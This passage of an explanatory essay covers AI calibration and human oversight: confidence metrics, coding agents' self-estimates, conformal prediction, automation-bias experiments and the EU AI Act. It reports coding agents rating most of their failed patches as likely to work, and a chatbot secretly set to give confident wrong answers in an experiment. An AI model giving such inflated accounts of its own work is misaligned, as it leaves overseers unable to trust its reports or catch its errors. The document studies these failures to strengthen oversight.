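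The ECE depends on how the matches are grouped. The same matches give 0.25 with five groups of two and 0.42 with ten groups of one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that includes its own experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that small groups bias the ECE upwards and that the choice of groups can change which method scores best. They recommend also reporting the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. For these matches it is 0.29.

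### Overconfident networks and the search for their errors

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated. A network's highest output probability, which people often read as its chance of being right, did not reliably match how often the network was right. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class comes first. Researchers choose the constant using labelled cases kept out of training.

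In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) trained a network to classify colour photographs of faces, applied temperature scaling, and tested it on greyscale photographs. Accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Among confident predictions of one class, a random sample contained nearly twice as many errors as the network's confidence scores implied.

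Other researchers looked for individual high-confidence errors. Attenberg and colleagues paid people for each one they found and let them decide where to look. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method groups a model's confident predictions by their features and scores. It then repeatedly picks a group and asks a person to label one case from it, returning more often to groups where it has found errors. When they tested it on a classifier trained without white or brown dogs, the method picked the groups containing white chihuahuas and brown dogs much more often than white cats.

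That search works only if the recorded features differ between the bad cases and the good ones. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which they don't. A model uses students' activity on a maths course's online platform to predict who will pass. Most past students already knew much of the material, so the model learned to associate spending little time on the videos with passing. It therefore confidently predicts that a struggling student who also skips the videos will pass, and the student gets no help and fails. Prior knowledge would have distinguished this student from the others, but the platform didn't record it.

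Bennette and colleagues raised a different objection to the earlier searches. Even calibrated scores allow for some confident errors, so the team divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the scores. They first recalibrated every network so that a high ratio would not merely reflect poor overall calibration.

The recalibrated scores for photographs of cats and dogs were close to right on average, and the earlier searches found errors at about the rate the scores implied. Bennette and colleagues then searched for images whose predicted label changed after smaller pixel changes than was usual for their scores. The first 20 images this search found contained four times as many errors as the scores implied, and the first 50 contained more than twice as many. The errors were generally pale dogs, or dogs on pale backgrounds, that the network had labelled as cats. The researchers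 had created this weakness by removing black cats from the training data, and a ratio from a selected sample can't prove overconfidence. But the result is strong evidence that scores that are about right on average can be badly wrong for a recognisable group.

### Coding agents that estimate their own success

An agent that repairs software takes many steps, and its user may want to know whether to trust the result before reading the code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could provide that information. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automated tests hidden from the agents determined whether each solution worked.

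For every attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before work began, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it could inspect the finished code changes, called a patch. Because the model was the same throughout, differences between the estimates came from the available information and the instructions, not from the model's ability.

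| Model | True success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE after | ECE after, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three models overestimated their success by a wide margin, and their estimates barely separated working patches from broken ones. In the standard review after the work, 72% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, so a team that accepted every patch at or above that threshold would have accepted most of the broken ones. The opposite mistake was rare, as only 11% of estimates for successful attempts across all the methods fell below 30%.

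Seeing the finished patch gave the agents more information but did not improve the ranking. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, though the intervals are too wide to establish a real decline. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and for Claude it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, and the agent said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent saw a tidy implementation, but the patch failed.

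Estimates made during the work looked more cautious but were hardly more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

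Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped more, reducing overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, the standard reviewer estimated that a one-line fix to a library catalogue had an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer correctly found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard ones.

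Part of the improvement came from greater pessimism. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, so the bug-finding prompt did not help it tell them apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for broken ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger drops for broken patches suggest that the prompt uncovered real faults, though neither model's difference was statistically significant with so few tasks.

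Asking several models would not have solved the problem either. Before work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. Much of this agreement came from all three models predicting success. Under the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were correct in 38% of those.

The study covers only coding, relies on prompts without special training, and includes just 22 successes for Gemini. All three models now have successors, which may look less overconfident only because they solve more tasks. If an agent always predicted a 75% chance of success and its success rate rose from 35% to 75%, its overconfidence would disappear, but its estimates would still not help identify which tasks it had failed.

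### A calibration error of 0.01

Kaddour and colleagues also tried recalibrating GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which passes every score through a fitted S-shaped curve so that the scores match the observed success rate. This cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They do not say whether they fitted the curve on separate tasks, so the 0.01 may understate the error on new tasks. They report no AUROC for the recalibrated scores, but it must still be 0.58 because this kind of recalibration keeps the cases in the same order.

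The ten record matches, for example, have an average score of 0.82, but only 60% are right. If the agency replaced each score s with 0.60 + (s − 0.82)/10, the new scores would run from 0.58 to about 0.62. With the same two groups, the ECE would fall from 0.22 to about 0.01, but the AUROC would still be 0.58. Match 2, which was wrong with a score of 0.96, would score 0.61 and still rank above five of the six right matches.

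The agency now knows that about four in ten matches are wrong. At a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, it should send all of them to clerks. But it can't use the scores to pick out the wrong matches and let the rest through. Similarly, a software team with well-calibrated estimates from GPT would know that about a third of the patches work, but would have to examine nearly all of them to find out which.

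Lin and colleagues measured an extreme case in ALFWorld, the simulated environment in which Zhang and colleagues tested when to intervene. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B stated its probability of completing a household task after every step. The AUROC was 0.293, so its confidence tended to be higher in attempts that failed. The researchers recalibrated the estimates with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may rise or stay level but never fall. Because success tended to become less likely as stated confidence rose, the best-fitting curve was almost flat, and the agent's estimate became about 11% at every step. The calibration error fell from 0.650 to below 0.001, which would have ranked this method first in a comparison based on calibration alone, but the AUROC rose only to 0.498, or chance.

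In another experiment by the same researchers, recalibrating with 25 labelled attempts improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 improved it almost every time. Even with more data, the recalibrated estimates never ranked the attempts better than the original estimates had.

### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent's confidence in each step can be well calibrated while its confidence in the whole task is badly wrong. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A user who sees 95% at every step may expect a much higher chance of success.

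Even 36% is only a guess about the whole task, because it assumes independence. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task whose outcome depends on one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance of success, and so does the task. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong both times. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the correct formula is

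P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a task has 20 steps and an agent succeeds at each 95% of the time, its chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap. The agent completes 95% of its tasks if all the failures occur in the same one attempt in 20, and none if exactly one step fails in every attempt. Calculating the exact chance requires multiplying together each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded, which ordinary step scores don't measure.

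In ALFWorld, where a planning program could judge each step, failures tended to occur in the same runs. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them all without an error, while the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplying measured success rates therefore underestimated the agent's success. When the researchers instead multiplied a model's confidence scores across chains of four questions, overconfidence accumulated, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

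An agent can also shift from underconfidence to overconfidence as it works on a task. Lin and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different articles. The agent had at most six steps per question, and after each one it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It underestimated its success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 at the sixth. Pooling all 954 estimates gave an ECE of 0.125, which looks moderate because estimates that were too low partly cancelled those that were too high within the groups used to calculate it.

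The agent was overconfident late in tasks because long attempts usually failed and its stated confidence did not fall enough to match. Of the attempts that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the sixth. Recalibrating all the estimates together reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. The pooled figure obscures these late errors, which matter most to a human monitor because the fewest steps remain to rescue the task. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap between confidence and success rate separately for each stage.

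The same experiment also tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 300 questions in August 2026. It answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for the Qwen agent, but it was worse calibrated, with an ECE about twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late, although the late figure rests on only 13 estimates. Its confidence did rank attempts better than the number of steps taken did. These results cover one model on one set of short tasks, so they can't settle how newer systems behave.

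On longer tasks in ALFWorld, late overconfidence was 42 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 for Llama. In attempts that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents reported about 85% confidence in that action, and only about one in ten of these attempts went on to succeed. Such errors are especially damaging because the agent builds on them. For Qwen, the step count alone would have given a monitor a better signal than the agent's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.533.

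Instead of asking an agent how confident it is, one can run it several times and check whether it does the same thing. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared this approach with self-assessment and with scores based on the probabilities of the agent's words, using five models, most of them small, on 478 tasks that involve using software tools in conversation with a user. Agreement across repeated runs was often the best predictor of success, and self-assessment was usually the best of the methods that need little computation. No method was reliable everywhere. For example, the probability of an agent's first action had AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.69 across models and tasks. Many of the uncertainty intervals extended about 0.10 on either side of the estimate.

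Repetition has limits that these averages don't show. A model that makes the same mistake every time will give perfectly consistent answers. Lin and colleagues also point out that repeating a task may be impossible when its actions change the world. For example, an agency can't send a refusal letter four times as a test.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which proposed the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, Kalai and colleagues argue that language models give confident answers with little basis because of how developers train and test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

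In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each know 60 answers and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model guesses all 40 and scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. The other leaves them blank and scores 60, with none wrong. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score gets the one that makes the errors. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score about −20 and the developer would choose the other.

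Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that a language model calibrated on its training text must sometimes invent facts of a kind that appear only once in that text, and that the minimum rate of invention rises with the number of such facts. This explains why models have doubtful answers to guess at. Calibration is still a worthwhile aim, as Lin and colleagues stress, because a poorly calibrated model may also invent facts and give no usable warning when it does.

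Some evidence suggests that later training makes models' stated confidence less reliable. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath's team also found that training on human feedback could make the models' reports of confidence less reliable. Before starting a coding task, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but its true success rate was 22%. This also looks more like a habit of stating certainty than a considered forecast. None of this evidence separates the effect of test scoring from the effects of the rest of a model's training.

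Changing how answers are graded can remove the reward for guessing, but it can't by itself enable a model to tell good answers from bad ones. If the matching program abstained on its five lowest-scoring matches, two of the five it still reported would be wrong, the same 40% as before. Abstaining reduces the error rate only if wrong matches tend to score lower than correct ones. With AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, the coding agents would have had to abstain on a large share of their successful work to avoid most of their failures.

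### Repairing the model

Those AUROCs may understate what is possible, because Kaddour and colleagues measured only what prompts could elicit, and a model may contain more information about its errors than its answers show. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which small classifiers used a language model's internal activity to identify unanswerable questions and early signs of invented facts before these appeared in the text. Developers can also train a separate model to predict success from a complete record of an agent's work. Lin and colleagues conclude that one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, achieved good calibration and good discrimination on eight sets of tasks. If these results extend to systems in use, repairing the model would have a large advantage over any outside check, because it would flag doubtful cases at little extra cost each.

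Ensembles use disagreement among several models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. With a single language model there is no disagreement to measure, so the standard formula attributes all its uncertainty to chance, including the part that comes from missing knowledge. Because training several large models is expensive, researchers usually vary a small added component instead. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. For example, five networks trained on the same images of black dogs would probably all label a white dog as a cat.

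Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers rather than a score, and it guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the agency has 99 past claims with known outcomes. For each claim, it records one minus the probability the model gave the correct decision. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its limit. For a new claim, it keeps every possible decision for which one minus the model's probability is no higher than the limit.

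The guarantee requires the new claim to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 claims is equally likely. The new claim's number is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the limit at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets. In KnowNo, a system for robots, the robot acts if one action remains in the set and asks a person for help if several do. The agency could likewise send a claim to a clerk whenever both "pay" and "refuse" remain.

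However, the 90% is an average over all claims. The guarantee would still hold if the sets contained the correct decision for all 9,000 ordinary claims and for none of the 1,000 common-name claims. The agency could calibrate the two groups separately, but only if it already knew that common names were a problem.

Exchangeability fails more completely when the cases change. If the agency extends the program to a region with fewer surnames, a new claim from there is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Agents break the assumption as they work, because each action changes the situation for the next one. Statisticians have extended conformal methods to some kinds of shift, and to settings where outcomes arrive in time to adjust the limit. Lin and colleagues note that standard methods still don't directly cover tasks in which each step depends on everything before it.

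Training a model to abstain similarly depends on the examples used. Developers can reward a model for declining questions it tends to get wrong, but they need labelled examples of those questions, and the reward may also teach it to report less doubt without removing the cause. A classifier trained without photographs of white dogs has had no chance to learn to abstain on them. A few labelled photographs of white dogs would reveal the fault and help to correct it. Until someone collects them, the scores will keep appearing sound in tests on the original kind of photograph.

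## Experiments on whether reviewers catch confident errors

A person who reviews a model's output may notice an error even when the model's scores give no sign of it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how often people do this in a simulated flight task. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

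The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six others, and for the remaining six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students could therefore have caught every error by checking the gauges and map, although nothing in the aid's messages showed which messages to doubt.

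People who work with such an aid can make omission errors, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, which means following the aid when it is wrong. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

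The aid still helped overall. Students who had it got 88.7 of the 100 events right on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But of the average aided student's 11.3 mistakes, 6.4 fell on the 12 events the aid got wrong, where the student's own judgement mattered most.

The students followed most of the aid's false instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

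Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

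In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Neither kind of error changed measurably when students worked with a second crew member, were told that they must verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

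Omission errors may be harder to prevent because there is no output to doubt and no score to display. Language models can also make these errors when asked a narrow question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. Shin did not test human reviewers, but a doctor who read only the nodule report would be in the same position as Skitka's students when the aid gave no alert.

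### Doctors given wrong advice

The students had no expertise of their own, but another experiment tested specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

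| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnostic accuracy, while incorrect advice lowered it significantly below the unaided level.

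Training in how to evaluate AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. Every participant had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

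NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the 44 participants consulted the recommendations, and that those who received flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All of them had taken the course, so the result can't show whether doctors who hadn't taken it would have done worse.

Some of this may be a general readiness to accept advice. Shin cites a study in which doctors given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than doctors given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. If people defer to both equally, the special danger of automation comes less from how each reviewer reacts than from how many reviewers receive the same wrong advice.

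The people who gain most from a model's help may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the models' answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared. An organisation that uses software to let junior staff do specialist work therefore risks losing the expertise needed to notice when the software is wrong.

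### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps control of the judgement. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes quickly to mind as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents.

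Some participants worked alone, while others could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. It presented the wrong answers confidently, without acknowledging any uncertainty.

In the first experiment, people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, participants solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers they received rose.

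The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. But the overlap is also a problem, because a reviewer prone to the same mistake as the machine is not independent of it. If a clerk would also assume that two records with the same name and birthday belong to one person, the clerk's approval of the match adds little protection.

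In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. But these participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it. They received the payment and feedback together, so it's unclear which mattered more. A benefits clerk usually gets neither, and may never hear about a wrongly refused claimant who doesn't appeal.

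Pooling the experiments shows what happened when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and got the right answer | Rejected it but were still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| 30-second limit | 80.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |

Under time pressure, most people who rejected a wrong answer failed to find the right one. A reviewer with 30 seconds may therefore detect an error but not correct it.

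The puzzles were low-stakes and the chatbot was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, which limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. Reviewers might try harder when a claimant's rent depends on the outcome, but they might also check less carefully when errors are rare.

With that caution, the experiments offer a check on the assumption that clerks at the benefits agency catch 60% of errors. At that rate, flagging the common-name claims saves 13,000. If clerks catch 35%, the rate at which Skitka's students resisted false instructions, the flag saves only 5,500. At the 20% rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, it saves 1,000, and below about 17% the review costs more than it saves. Clerks may catch more errors than this in flagged claims, because the participants weren't warned which outputs were doubtful.

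### Does showing a confidence score help?

Displaying a confidence score could warn reviewers that a model is uncertain, but experiments have found little benefit on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that displaying the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also describes the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent.

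Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest one reason in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Their participants used census data to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants could see the model's confidence, they relied on the model more where its confidence was higher, but their decisions did not become more accurate. They had little information that the model lacked, so a low score gave them reason to doubt its answer but didn't help them find a better one. A reviewer who can get more information, such as a clerk who can telephone the employer, is in a stronger position to correct the model.

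*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

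Qazi and colleagues averaged ratings from three language models of different families instead of using ChatGPT's own confidence, so a recommendation could be wrong and sound certain but still get a poor rating. This makes the result better evidence for showing reviewers ratings from a second source than for showing them a model's own score. The physicians received both kinds of cue together, so the gain may not come from the case-by-case ratings alone.

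Another option is to use conformal prediction to show reviewers a set of possible answers. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set. This works because the set excludes some wrong answers that people would otherwise pick. But if the set leaves out the right answer, the reviewer can't choose it. A set containing only one wrong answer also looks as certain as a set containing only the right one.

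None of these methods protects a reviewer from a score that is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Li and colleagues deliberately gave participants overconfident or underconfident scores. Overconfident scores led people to accept too many wrong answers, and underconfident ones led them to reject too many right ones. Participants had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

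Reviewers can therefore catch fewer errors with a wrong score than with no score. Suppose that clerks review all 10,000 claims and catch 80% of the errors with low scores, 20% of those with high scores, and 35% when they see no score. These rates are invented, but their order matches the experiments. If the software correctly gives low scores to the common-name claims, the clerks catch 258 of the 390 errors. With no scores, they catch about 137. If the software gives every claim a high score, they catch 78, because high scores lead them to look less closely at the claims that need attention.

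This is a realistic danger with the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, which rated most of their failed patches as likely to work.

Readers also infer confidence from the way an answer is written. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read language models' explanations and judge how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the internal probabilities, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

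Such rewriting makes the model's internal uncertainty explicit in its output. It can't help with high-confidence errors, where the internal probability is also high, so there is no hidden uncertainty to express.

The form of an explanation can also have unexpected effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting a model's reasoning to radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade summary of the study, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses increased the risk of following a wrong suggestion, even though doctors know the format well and it seems like an honest way to express doubt.

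On this evidence, a confidence score is worth showing when it tends to be low on the cases the model gets wrong and the reviewer has a way to find the right answer. An organisation should test the first condition on its own cases before showing reviewers the score.

### When reviewers do help

Reviewers sometimes catch most of a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented claims) in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these claims, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. In one case, the model described a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't mention, so the cardiologist could find the error by comparing the two. The cardiologists described many of the errors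 as mild. The 6.5% comes from their own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

Across experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate, which fits the Columbia River results. Weaker reviewers could still be useful, because average accuracy counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. A reviewer who catches a few disastrous errors could be worth having even if accuracy falls slightly.

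An independent source of information is probably the most important condition, since the cardiologists could not have recognised the invented feature without one. But having the information is not enough. Skitka's students had fully reliable gauges on the same screen as the aid but still followed two thirds of its false instructions. The pilots also had five other indicators of fire. People also check less when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that they defer to a model more when its output is hard to verify.

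One way to make people use the information is to have them judge the case before they see the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. At the benefits agency, a clerk would read Ana's payslips and enter her income before the screen showed the warehouse wage. Any disagreement between the two figures would then be obvious, whatever the matching score.

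This takes longer than approving a decision already on the screen, and the software no longer saves the clerk much work. If it doubled the cost of a review from 5 to 10, reviewing the 1,000 common-name claims would cost 10,000, and the clerks would have to catch at least a third of the 300 errors to justify that cost. The method therefore makes most sense for a limited number of claims that there is already reason to doubt, such as those from people with common names.

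Even a reviewer who knows what to look for can miss errors under time pressure. The 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment is severe, but an agency that expects clerks to clear hundreds of cases a day imposes something similar. Such an agency may keep the approval step in its procedure but leave clerks no time to check the payslips or make the phone call.

The effect of reviewers' authority is harder to judge from these experiments, because every participant could reject the machine's output without asking anyone. A clerk may have to write a justification for overriding the software but not for agreeing with it, or may have a manager who counts overrides as delays. In real cases, that pressure can be strong. The experiments may therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers would stop at work.

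Sterz and colleagues combine these points in a definition of effective oversight with four conditions. A reviewer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. The reviewer also needs self-control, which fatigue or a very dull task can undermine, and fitting intentions, meaning a willingness to reduce the risk.

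Their conditions require only enough knowledge to act on. A clerk who sees Ana's refusal but not the 0.96, and doesn't know that the match relied on a name and birthday, has too little. So does a clerk who sees the 0.96 but doesn't know how often such scores are wrong among people with common names. In both cases, the clerk might have full power to stop the refusal and still have no reason to.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi proposed in 2026 that users state their reasons before approving an AI agent's action. Writing a reason would interrupt the habit of clicking "approve", and anyone who audited the approvals later could see if a reason was empty or circular. None of the experiments above compared approvals with and without such a step, so they provide only indirect evidence. Skitka's "Verify" prompts had no effect, which suggests that a reminder to think is too weak. Requiring a reason demands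 more of users than a reminder does, but a clerk could meet the requirement by copying the software's explanation. It would probably work better if the reason had to cite something outside the software, such as a payslip.

### What the law assumes about reviewers

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on reviewers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

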